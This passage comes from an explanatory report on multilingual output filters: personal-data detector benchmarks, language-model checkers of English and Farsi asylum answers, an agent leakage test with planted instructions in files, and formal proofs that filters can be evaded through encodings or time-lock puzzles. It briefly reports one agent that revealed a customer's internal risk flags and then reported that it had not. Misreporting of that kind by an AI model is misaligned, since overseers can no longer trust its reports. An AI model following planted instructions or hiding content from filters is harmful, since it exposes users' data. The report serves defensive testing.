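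The 25 languages include two varieties each of French, Portuguese and Chinese. Hindi is the only South Asian language, so Urdu and Bengali are missing, as is Swahili. The data failed only one of the benchmark's six release checks, because the generator had trouble splitting some names into their parts, particularly those with patronymics or compound surnames.

All the text is synthetic, and the researchers haven't tested whether detectors rank the same way on real documents. Claude Opus 4.6 helped compile the list of formats that personal data can take, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of three models that graded the records. This could have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a detector, but the researchers didn't test for it.

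People also had trouble with the sensitivity levels. When two annotators checked 510 items, agreement on sensitivity was 90.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.25. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, chance alone would give about 87% agreement. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is very common, so the kappa of 0.25 may understate the quality of the labels. Even so, Presidio's large gap between levels is more reliable evidence than a difference of a few points between two other detectors.

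### One detector, scores from 0.39 to 0.94

Results for the same detector vary widely between tests. *REDACT* reports an F1 of about 0.5 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, while OpenAI reports one above 0.9. Two other teams compared their own detectors with Privacy Filter. *Meddies-PII* (2026) presents a model for medical text. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a model derived from GLiNER and tests it on SPY, a collection of English legal and medical texts with invented personal data.

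| Test by | Material | Privacy Filter, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| De Bourcy and colleagues | PII-Masking-300k, six languages, corrected labels | 0.94 |
| Uppala | sample from the same collection | 0.86 |
| *Meddies-PII* | its own benchmark | 0.54 |
| Vats and colleagues | REDACT, any overlap | 0.51 |
| Uppala | SPY, medical texts | 0.46 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | SPY, 100 medical texts | 0.39 |

Part of the difference comes from what each test counts as personal data. OpenAI left out types that Privacy Filter doesn't cover and corrected labels it considered wrong. SPY marks only data about the person asking the question. If a patient's question names a doctor, flagging the doctor's name counts as a false alarm, though many operators would want to mask it. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its token-level F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96, so the low initial score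 evidently had more to do with SPY's labeling rules than with trouble recognizing names.

The scores for other scripts are even further apart. On synthetic examples, de Bourcy and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.90 in Russian, 0.88 in Arabic and 0.76 in Hausa, the lowest of 13 languages. On a general collection for recognising people's names, Uppala measured 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Privacy Filter is meant to find private individuals, so it may leave out some public figures by design, but this doesn't explain why it scored so much lower in Ukrainian than in English. An operator with Ukrainian or Persian users shouldn't rely on OpenAI's synthetic results.

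### GLiNER2-PII and a rival trained on 35 languages

GLiNER2-PII recognises 42 types of personal data, from passport numbers to recovery codes, and an operator can choose among them without retraining. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on 4,910 synthetic texts in English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. On 200 English texts from SPY, it had an average F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.37 for Privacy Filter. GLiNER2-PII found about 70% of the items, but only about 35% of its findings were correct by SPY's rules. The paper has no results for the other six languages.

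*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) reports results on human-labelled text in English, German, Spanish, French, Arabic, Portuguese and Chinese. GLiNER2-PII scored 0.69, Presidio 0.61, and the strongest of five versions of Privacy Filter 0.37. Presidio and Privacy Filter ranked in the opposite order in REDACT. The test covers nearly everything an operator might want to mask, including organisations and places, which OpenAI's original model is designed to omit. It also gives full credit for finding an item but assigning it the wrong type. GLiNER2-PII had an advantage because the test ignored items that model has no label for.

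Graehl's own detector reached 0.88. Its training data covers 35 languages and combines labels from language models with existing human-labelled collections. Adding those collections raised F1 by ten points on human-labelled text but made almost no difference on text labelled by language models. The detector's lead over GLiNER2-PII also shrank from 19 points to 7 on the model-labelled text. Some of its advantage therefore seems to come from learning how particular annotators label text.

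Speed also matters because an output filter has to check every answer. On an ordinary processor, Graehl's type of model ran 4.9 times as fast as GLiNER2-PII. Language models small enough for a single graphics card were less accurate than Graehl's detector and roughly 30 to 1,100 times slower.

### Rules plus a language model

Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*. Their system, RECAP, covers 13 combinations of language and country. It uses patterns written for each country to find ID numbers and other data in regular formats, and GPT-4o to find everything else, including names, addresses, usernames and passwords.

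A string of digits may fit the patterns for several kinds of number, so GPT-4o chooses one label from the context. A pattern may also mark the 24 in "24 Lincoln Avenue" as someone's age, so a program removes any finding that sits inside a longer, higher-priority one, such as the full address. Finally, GPT-4o checks the remaining ages and card security codes against the surrounding sentences. Choosing between labels raised average F1 from 0.51 to 0.59, and the last two steps raised it to 0.66.

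GPT-4o alone reached 0.56. It was slightly more precise (80%, compared with 73% for RECAP) but found fewer items (44%, compared with 61%). Rajgarhia and colleagues also ran ordinary name-recognition models, which averaged 0.36. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Language and country | Name-recognition model | GPT-4o alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, Belgium | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
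| Chinese, Singapore | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Chinese, China | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, India | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Arabic, United Arab Emirates | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Swedish, Sweden | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

RECAP's score differs by 0.20 between the two kinds of Dutch. A single score for Dutch would hide this difference, although the two sets also contain different texts, and the Belgian set has only 45 texts. In Vietnamese, the name-recognition model scored highest, but its task was easier because it looked only for general types such as people, places and organisations. The baseline figures may also contain a mistake, because every count for the name-recognition model is identical for Brazil and Portugal, which is very unlikely for two different sets of texts.

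The design suits an output filter because the operator can add a new country by writing patterns and prompts, without training a model. However, it sends the text to GPT-4o up to three times, which adds delay and cost. Graehl warns that sending confidential text to an outside model exposes it to the model's provider. This matters most to operators who run their own chatbot model to keep data in-house.

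### Why translating first suits personal data poorly

An English detector that scans a translation finds personal data in the wrong text. Take an invented Hungarian answer:

> Nagy Anna címe: Petőfi utca 12, Szeged.

A good English translation is "Anna Nagy's address is 12 Petőfi Street, Szeged." An English detector can easily find the name and address in it, but the operator has to mask them in the Hungarian text.

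| Item | Characters in the Hungarian | Characters in the English |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Address | 17–38 | 24–47 |

The name happens to occupy the same positions in both texts, but masking characters 24–47 of the Hungarian would hide "utca 12, Szeged." and leave the street name, Petőfi, visible. Searching the original for the English findings doesn't work either, because neither "Anna Nagy" nor "12 Petőfi Street" occurs in it. A program could search for each word separately, but "nagy" also means "big" and may appear elsewhere in the answer, and "Street" doesn't appear at all. If the original were in another script, even the names wouldn't match.

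Developers who translate test data get around this by marking the personal data before translating. Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGraSCCo*, tagged the personal data in German medical texts and had GPT-4.1 translate them into nine languages with the tags in place. The translations kept 99.76% of the tags, after up to ten attempts for each document. An output filter can't tag the personal data first, because it translates the text in order to find that data.

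Baroud and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to replace names, streets and cities with ones that suit the target country. This makes better test data, since a Turkish hospital record full of German names would be unrealistic. But a filter needs the translator to copy every name exactly. If the translator changed names without being told to, the filter could not find them in the original text.

Translated text also has limits as training data. Graehl found that names in translated examples often didn't suit the new language, and that fixing this cost about as much as labelling original text. Baroud and colleagues trained a model on German alone and got F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.80 in the other nine languages. Adding a quarter of the available training data in the target language raised the scores to between 0.83 and 0.86. But the training and test sentences all came from the same 63 German documents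 or their translations, so a model may do worse on new records.

A language model that can read Hungarian doesn't need the translation. It can copy "Nagy Anna" from the original, and a program can then locate the name there, as in REDACT. If the name occurs more than once, the program has to mask every occurrence or keep track of which one the model copied.

Detectors that label text directly can also have trouble with exact positions, because a single token may join the last digit of an ID number to the full stop after it. In an early check by Graehl, only 92% of items began and ended at token boundaries. Chinese and Japanese make this harder because they don't put spaces between words. Graehl's detector therefore has a small extra step that can move each end of a finding by one character.

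Translation could still serve as a warning. If an English detector run on the translation finds a name that the Hungarian scan missed, the operator can withhold the answer or send the original to a slower check.

### Finding personal data and deciding whether to hide it

A detector can find a phone number, but the number alone doesn't show whether the user should see it, because it might belong to a restaurant or to a patient. Many researchers use a theory called contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with the patient's employer.

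Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 200 documents in *RedactionBench*. They separated items that anyone should hide, such as passwords, from items whose treatment depends on the context, and asked 85 people to black out parts of 48 documents. The participants hid 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless stretches of text between items visible. They hid 47.7% of the context-dependent items, though some people hid nearly all of these and others hardly any.

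On the same 48 documents, leading language models averaged 0.81 on the benchmark's score, and the participants' majority choices scored 0.77. Under this score, either decision on a context-dependent item is usually acceptable, as long as the edges of the blacked-out text are right. The models' lead therefore reflects accurate masking and doesn't show that they are better at deciding what should stay private.

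Laws also define the task differently. Baroud and colleagues point out that US health privacy rules list 18 types of data to remove, while the test under European law is whether someone could still reasonably identify the person. In one of their medical texts, a patient will miss an appointment because of a six-week cruise. That detail isn't on the US list, but a colleague might recognise the patient from it. Their model, when trained only on German data, had an F1 in Arabic of 0.86 for direct identifiers and 0.62 for indirect ones like the cruise.

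An operator therefore needs a written policy as well as a detector. The policy can account for facts the detector doesn't have, such as who is asking and whether the person named has consented. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested language models against 187 such policies instead of a fixed list of data types. More advanced models removed more of the forbidden information but still had trouble keeping the other information.

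## Language models as checkers of Farsi answers and multilingual agents

An operator with a written policy can give it to a general language model and ask whether each answer complies. This takes no training data, and the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. In Meta's translation study, Llama did a simpler version of this task, labelling texts as toxic or not. A policy can cover much more than toxicity, such as whether legal advice puts the person asking at risk.

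*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026) tested three such checkers on English and Farsi answers to questions about asylum. The tests used software from Mozilla.ai, a Mozilla company that makes open-source AI tools.

### Thirty asylum questions in two languages

The test has 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to guide interviews. Each question is in English and in a human-checked Farsi translation. In one, an Iranian asks whether their parents can send them money in cryptocurrency, and which regulations exempt education from sanctions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered every question in both languages, producing 180 answers.

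Pakzad and Nissani based the policy on six criteria: practicality, accuracy, safety, tone, fairness and access to information. The policy requires, for example, that answers on medical or legal matters recommend a qualified professional. A general safety policy would miss some dangers, such as telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy, which sounds harmless but could lead to arrest or deportation.

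The policy exists in English and in Farsi, with the same meaning. Each checker judged every answer under both versions. FlowJudge gave scores from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, with higher scores for better compliance. The third checker, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, only passed or failed each answer. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has worked on refugee issues, also rated the answers. These are the average scores for FlowJudge:

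| Answers | Human rating | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 |
| Gemini, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| Mistral, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
| Mistral, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The human rater scored every model's Farsi answers below its English ones. With the English policy, FlowJudge scored the Farsi answers higher for GPT-4o and Mistral. An operator who relied on FlowJudge would have thought that Mistral's answers were better in Farsi, when the human rater thought its Farsi answers were clearly worse.

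Glider was much stricter than the human rater. GPT-5 nano marked 18 of the 90 English answers as failing under the English policy and 7 under the Farsi policy, while the human rater marked 2 as failing. Of the 90 Farsi answers, GPT-5 nano marked 11 as failing under the English policy and 13 under the Farsi policy, while the human rater marked 5. Some of the extra failures may be reasonable, because the human labels counted an answer with up to three violations as a pass.

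Pakzad and Nissani don't report how often a verdict changed between the English and Farsi answers to the same question. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because the models wrote a separate answer in each language, so a lower score for the Farsi answer may be correct.

### When only the policy changed language

The comparison between policies is cleaner because the answer stays the same. Pakzad and Nissani counted a verdict as changed if the two scores differed by at least two points, or if one was a pass and the other a fail.

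| Checker | Verdicts that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 3 of 180 | 2% |
| GPT-5 nano, average of three runs | 27 of 180 | 15% |
| Glider | 78 of 180 | 43% |

FlowJudge's low rate isn't good evidence of consistency, because FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score, and a checker that gives every answer a 5 never changes its verdict.

Some of the other changes may be due to chance, because a language model can judge the same text differently on a second run. Glider ran only once. GPT-5 nano ran three times, but the published average doesn't show how often its verdict changed when the policy stayed in one language.

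### Invented terms and unchecked facts

The checkers also explained their verdicts, and these explanations contained errors that the scores don't show. Glider criticised an answer for misrepresenting "Qadiran" as a "Mujtahid", although neither word appeared in it. FlowJudge wrongly described another answer as discouraging medical help. Such fabrications were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. With the Farsi policy, one checker also treated a user as Syrian, though the question didn't mention a nationality.

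GPT-5 nano sometimes attributed content from the user's question to the answer. In one case, a user facing demands to unlock a phone in Croatia mentioned plans to buy a new phone and open new accounts. GPT-5 nano failed the answer partly for discussing these steps, which the user had raised. An output filter with this fault could block a careful answer because of what the user wrote.

The three checkers judged whether answers were factual, though none of them could look anything up. When a user in Milan asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the models gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers didn't always match. FlowJudge nevertheless described answers to this question as factual and fully compliant.

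Web search may help checkers, but the first results are modest. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), a later Mozilla.ai post, reports that 35 conference participants compared checkers with and without search, and the verdicts agreed 90% of the time. But GPT-5 nano made only 0.2 tool calls per run, against 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the agreement came from a checker that rarely searched.

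### What a test of this size can show

Thirty questions are enough to expose a large fault, such as Glider's, and to collect examples of errors, but too few to measure recall. In the GPT-5 nano comparison, the human rater marked only 7 of the 180 answers as failures. If a checker caught five of those, its true recall could plausibly be from 36% to 92%.

Small differences between the averages also mean little. The human ratings of GPT-4o's Farsi answers averaged 3.66 on FlowJudge's scale and 2.93 on Glider's, which starts one point lower, so the second average should have been about 2.66. Only one person rated the answers, so the ratings don't show how often another Farsi speaker would have disagreed.

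### Agents and private data in nine languages

A much larger test comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a since-renamed group of government bodies. The network published the results in July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

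The test covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Two unnamed models acted as agents: A, a larger closed model, and B, a smaller open one. In each language, both received 77 tasks about fraud and 79 about leaking sensitive information. The leakage tasks were of three kinds:

- In 29, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history.
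- In 25, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger.
- In 25, a harmless request could go wrong through carelessness. One asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

The tools were simulated, so no real data leaked. Two other models, C and D, judged everything the agents did, and people who knew the language labelled the same records without seeing the models' judgments.

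Seah and colleagues report pass rates rather than leak rates. An agent could fail a harmless task by leaking data, but also by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly. A pass rate of 52% therefore doesn't mean that the agent leaked data in the other 48% of tasks. These are the results for the leakage tasks in six languages:

| Language | Agent A passed | Agent B passed | Judge C disagreed with people | Judge D disagreed with people |
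|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59–62% | 9–14% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 57% | 24% | 20% | 34% |
| Hindi | 52% | 25% | 25% | 52% |
| Swahili | 52% | 24% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 46% | 29% | 52% | 65% |
| Korean | 45% | 18% | 25% | 28% |

The English pass rates are ranges because national teams gave slightly different results for the same tasks.

The failure rate on harmful requests is the closest measure to a leak rate, because an agent failed a request by complying with it fully or partly. Agent A passed 31–34% of these requests in English, 24% in Japanese, 21% in Swahili and 17% in Mandarin.

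An agent can also have a higher pass rate because it is less capable. Agent B's pass rate on the leakage tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results suspects that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

The Korean team compared each English task's labels with those of its Korean translation, including for the fraud tasks. Of 112 results that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean. Only 9 results failed in English but passed in Korean.

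### How often the judges disagreed with people

*International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that judge C disagreed with people about 23% of the time and judge D about 28%, across all languages and both kinds of task. The Mandarin rates in the table are too high to fit the overall ranges that Seah and colleagues report, possibly because the Mandarin team counted tasks that people could not assess.

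The judges were usually more lenient than people. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a fail, but some judges marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished the task. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people.

These rates combine two problems. A judge may misread an agent's behaviour in any language, or it may judge the same behaviour differently depending on the language. The Canadian team separated the two by looking for cases where people gave the English and Farsi versions the same label but the judge gave them different ones. This happened in 5% of cases for judge C and 15% for judge D, whose developer lists only English as a supported language.

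The Canadian team also suggested putting a small safety classifier, Granite Guardian, in front of the agents. It flagged 96.5% of the leakage prompts in both Farsi and Telugu. The team gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how often the classifier also flags harmless prompts.

### Why a model can understand Farsi and still judge it unevenly

A model learns a language mostly from ordinary text, but it learns what counts as safe from a much smaller amount of safety training. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, that training rarely covers languages other than English, and when it does, it covers only a few that have plenty of data. A model may therefore translate a Farsi answer correctly but be unreliable at judging whether the answer's warning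 is clear enough.

Differences in how languages express refusal can make it harder to tell whether a model has refused or complied. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) observed in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, an earlier test by the same network, that models avoid direct refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, where these would be impolite. A judge that expects a plain "no" could mistake a polite refusal for agreement. In Swahili, Telugu and several other languages, some answers opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

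A model's consistency across languages also depends on the type of harm it is judging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 356 English question-and-answer pairs into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six models then judged every version. Most were more consistent across languages on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where a verdict depends more on interpretation.

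A checker can have high raw agreement between languages and still flag different answers in each. The model Command-A's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.09. Suppose a checker flags one of 100 answers in English and a different one in Farsi. Its verdicts agree on 98 answers, but kappa is about −0.01 because it never flags the same answer in both languages.

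None of these studies isolates a single cause. Mistranslation explains only some of the extreme cases that Zhang and colleagues found. In others, the translations were perfect, and native speakers pointed to cultural differences instead.

### A sound test of a multilingual filter

The Frontier Model Forum reports that most current safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Its brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, but much of its advice applies to other filters. It recommends full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for more languages, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since a safe result could come from either the model or its filter.

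To test the filter alone, an operator should give it a fixed set of answers instead of having a model write new ones each time. The set should include harmful answers in each language and harmless ones that closely resemble them. For the asylum chatbot, a harmful Farsi answer might refer a political refugee to the Iranian embassy, while the harmless version might refer them to a legal aid office. For personal data, one answer could contain a private person's mobile number and the other an aid agency's public hotline.

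Translating these answers makes languages comparable because the content stays the same. But translations can miss harms that have no English equivalent, so the Frontier Model Forum also wants tests that native speakers write from scratch. An operator should report results for the two sets separately.

Native speakers should label every answer without seeing the filter's result. Each answer should have at least two labelers, because Vij and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

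Narrow questions make the labels more reliable. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a follow-up by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) asked, for example, whether any email disclosed API keys rather than "sensitive information". They also marked a criterion "not applicable" when an agent never reached the risky step. In one set of runs, an agent met 227 of the 283 safety criteria that applied, or 80%. Counting the 67 "not applicable" criteria as met would have raised this to 84%.

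For agents, the test should include what they send to tools, which Bedrock's personal-data filter doesn't scan. The test shouldn't rely only on an agent's own report of what it revealed. In one of Baek and colleagues' examples, an agent told a customer about the company's internal risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it hadn't revealed them.

The operator can then calculate recall and the false-positive rate for each language, and for each script if there are several. Suppose a filter checks 250 harmful answers in English and their Farsi translations:

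| | Caught in Farsi | Missed in Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 165 | 35 |
| Missed in English | 10 | 40 |

Recall is 80% in English and 70% in Farsi. Only the 45 answers with different verdicts affect the gap, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

where b is 35, c is 10 and n is 250. This gives 2.6 percentage points, so the gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about 5. With two unrelated sets of 250 answers, the margin would be about 7.5.

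The test needs a larger set of harmless answers because false alarms should be rare. If the filter flags 20 of 1,000 harmless Farsi answers, its actual false-positive rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. The operator should also run the whole test more than once with the same policy to see how many verdicts change by chance.

A model judge could label a larger set more cheaply, but the Frontier Model Forum advises first checking its labels against people's labels in each language. If a judge is wrong about 23% of answers, even a perfect filter will appear wrong about 23% of them.

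## Formal limits on filtering what a model writes

Two theoretical papers argue that training a filter on more Farsi or adding a decoder for another encoding can never make its coverage complete. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where a reader knows how to undo a rewriting that the filter can't undo. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the filter has too little computing time to find what a text contains.

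### When only the reader knows the code

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a function f with a set P of permitted texts:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′, a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer"

The rule that defines P can concern an answer's form or its meaning. A program can check exactly whether an answer contains a string in the format of an email address. A rule about whether an answer reveals a private person's address concerns meaning, because the model could spell the address out in words.

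Some rules about meaning are impossible to check in every case. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, implies that no algorithm can always determine how an arbitrary program will behave. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise all harmful code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

The paper's main result covers answers of limited length. A rewritten text counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can reverse the rewriting. The result assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting a user requests, and that the filter has no information about which rewritings the user can reverse. The filter must then permit either every text or none.

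The simplest case of the proof uses two texts: A, which the filter permits, and B, which it forbids. One possible rewriting swaps A and B and leaves every other text unchanged. If the user knows this rewriting, A may be an encoded version of B, so the filter has to forbid A too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that forbids at least one text has to forbid them all.

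Adding more decoders doesn't solve this. A toy model with only ten possible answers has 10! (3,628,800) reversible ways to rewrite its answers as one another. Trying them all would be useless, because for any two answers, at least one of these rewritings turns the first into the second.

The proof covers the worst case, and a real user would rarely have such a code ready. The later published version, *Position* (2024), acknowledges that requiring a guarantee for every text may be too conservative. The result also does not apply if the filter reads the prompt along with the answer, which is another reason to check both.

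A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss information that someone pieces together from several answers. A patient's job, age and home town may each be harmless but together identify the patient. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limiting how much forbidden information is expected to leak over a set number of exchanges, instead of passing or failing each answer.

### When the filter runs out of time

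Ball and colleagues don't need the reader to know a secret code. Their main results depend on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that opens only after a set time. The version they use is

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

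where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in a row. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by first dividing the exponent 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the primes, and keeping only the remainder.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11 (so n is 77), r is 2 and t is 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and ends at 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. Real puzzles use primes so large that the solver can't find them in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, so the results rest on an assumption, though cryptographers widely accept it.

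The paper's first theorem, which concerns prompts, assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internal workings and must let ordinary prompts through. Ball and colleagues construct a model that has time to solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt, while the filter can't detect that the prompt contains one. If the user and the model share a secret key, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result then covers any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation.

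A separate theorem covers output filters that see both the prompt and the answer and may even run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues represent harm by a function H, called a harmfulness oracle, which is 0 for a harmless answer and higher for a more harmful one. It stands for an answer's eventual consequences in the world, so neither the model nor the filter can consult it. The theorem states that for any model M with sufficiently varied answers, there is another model M′ and another measure of harm H′ such that

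- H′ rates the answers of M′ as harmful, and
- no efficient filter can tell the answers of M′ from those of M.

In outline, the proof constructs M′ so that its answers contain locked content but otherwise vary just as M's do. A filter that could tell the two models apart could also detect something about the puzzle without doing the work of solving it, which contradicts the assumption. H′ has no time limit, so it can solve the puzzle and rate the content.

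The theorem allows a free choice of both the model and the measure of harm. The paper acknowledges that the models it constructs may behave in contrived ways, and that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a filter from finding a plainly written phone number.

The theorems show only that filters fail for some models, so Quanta Magazine's headline overstates them. Ball and colleagues reasonably reply in the 2026 version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a filter an outside body imposes on all models has to work whatever their internals, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee.

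### Accidental and deliberate misses

An ordinary Swahili or Urdu answer contains no secret code or puzzle. Millions of people can read it, and a developer can train a filter to read it too. If the filter misses a threat in such an answer, the miss is accidental, and better data or an extra step may prevent the next miss. For example, Kabir and colleagues' Bangla classifier did far better on text in Latin letters once its training data included such text. Neither paper implies that such improvements must stop. Base64, hexadecimal and URL encoding are also public, so a filter can decode them.

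The theorems are about deliberate misses, in which someone has sought out a text because the filter fails on it. They don't show how common any kind of miss is.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can write any text of any length, a perfect filter exists only if an algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks the rule. Otherwise, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. The average error could still be tiny, because the model might almost never write those texts.

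If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, since it could be a list of every forbidden answer. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens, so nobody could write the list. The existence of a perfect filter in principle doesn't contradict Glukhov and colleagues, because they let the set of forbidden texts depend on what the reader can decode, whereas Amer and colleagues treat it as fixed.

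A low average error also says little about deliberate misses. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from people trying to defeat the filter, σ is their success rate, and λ is the minimum loss from each success.

Suppose a service gives a million answers, and 10,000 of them are harmful even though nobody tried to evade the filter. Better training data raises the filter's recall on these from 80% to 95%, so accidental misses fall from 2,000 to 500. Another 100 answers go to people trying to evade the filter, and 20 of those answers get past it. The new data may not change that number. If it doesn't, and each deliberate miss does 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, the 20 deliberate misses now do four times as much harm as the 500 accidental ones.

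An operator therefore needs to measure recall on ordinary answers in each language to find accidental misses. It also needs skilled testers to try to defeat the filter, so that it can estimate how often deliberate attempts succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made their systems more robust.

### Blocking text the filter can't read

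A filter can block any text that it can't decode or whose language it can't identify. Model Armor used to do the opposite, skipping text in an unexpected language.

The rule would inconvenience programmers, whose work is full of random identifiers and file checksums that contain no message to recover. It could be worse for speakers of languages the filter doesn't support. Protect AI's language scanner doesn't recognise Korean, for example, so a filter that relied on it might withhold every Korean answer. Unusual spellings of Roman Urdu could also trigger the rule. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking permitted text can be dangerous, because the text may contain a warning or remedy that someone needs.

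Suppose 1% of the million answers contain harmless but unreadable text, and blocking unreadable text stops 15 of the 20 deliberate misses. The service would withhold about 10,000 harmless answers, or 667 for each miss it prevents. That might be acceptable if the misses concerned weapons, but it would be hard to justify for insults.

The rule also can't stop everything. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* proves that harmful content can be hidden in text that looks ordinary. But the rule can make evasion less useful, because disguising content may make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how two forms of disguise affected Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that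 someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Operators can limit the damage by applying the rule only where unreadable text has no obvious use. Long random strings are rarely useful in answers from a clinic's chatbot, but they often are in answers from a programming assistant. When an answer is in an unrecognised language, the operator could send it to a human reviewer instead of blocking it, but the user would have to wait.

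### Allowing only approved answers

Glukhov and colleagues suggest choosing answers from a fixed set of templates, such as "Your appointment is on [date] at [time]." People can check all of the fixed wording in advance. With 200 templates in 17 languages, they would have 3,400 texts to check, which is a lot of work but feasible.

The blanks in a template still need rules, because a blank that accepts any text brings back the original problem. A program can check exactly that a blank contains a valid date, for example. Templates slow the accumulation of information over many exchanges but don't stop it. Each choice among 200 fixed answers carries at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, which is less than two random letters of the alphabet carry.

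A chatbot limited to templates can no longer answer most questions. Templates could work for appointments or parcel tracking, but an asylum seeker with an unusual case would get a stock reply or none.

An operator can restrict an agent's actions as well as its text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees every action and can stop any banned one in time. Such a monitor could, for instance, stop an agent from sending any email. To block only harmful emails, it would again have to judge the text, and banning all email would deprive users of a useful tool.

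### Using a checker as capable as the model

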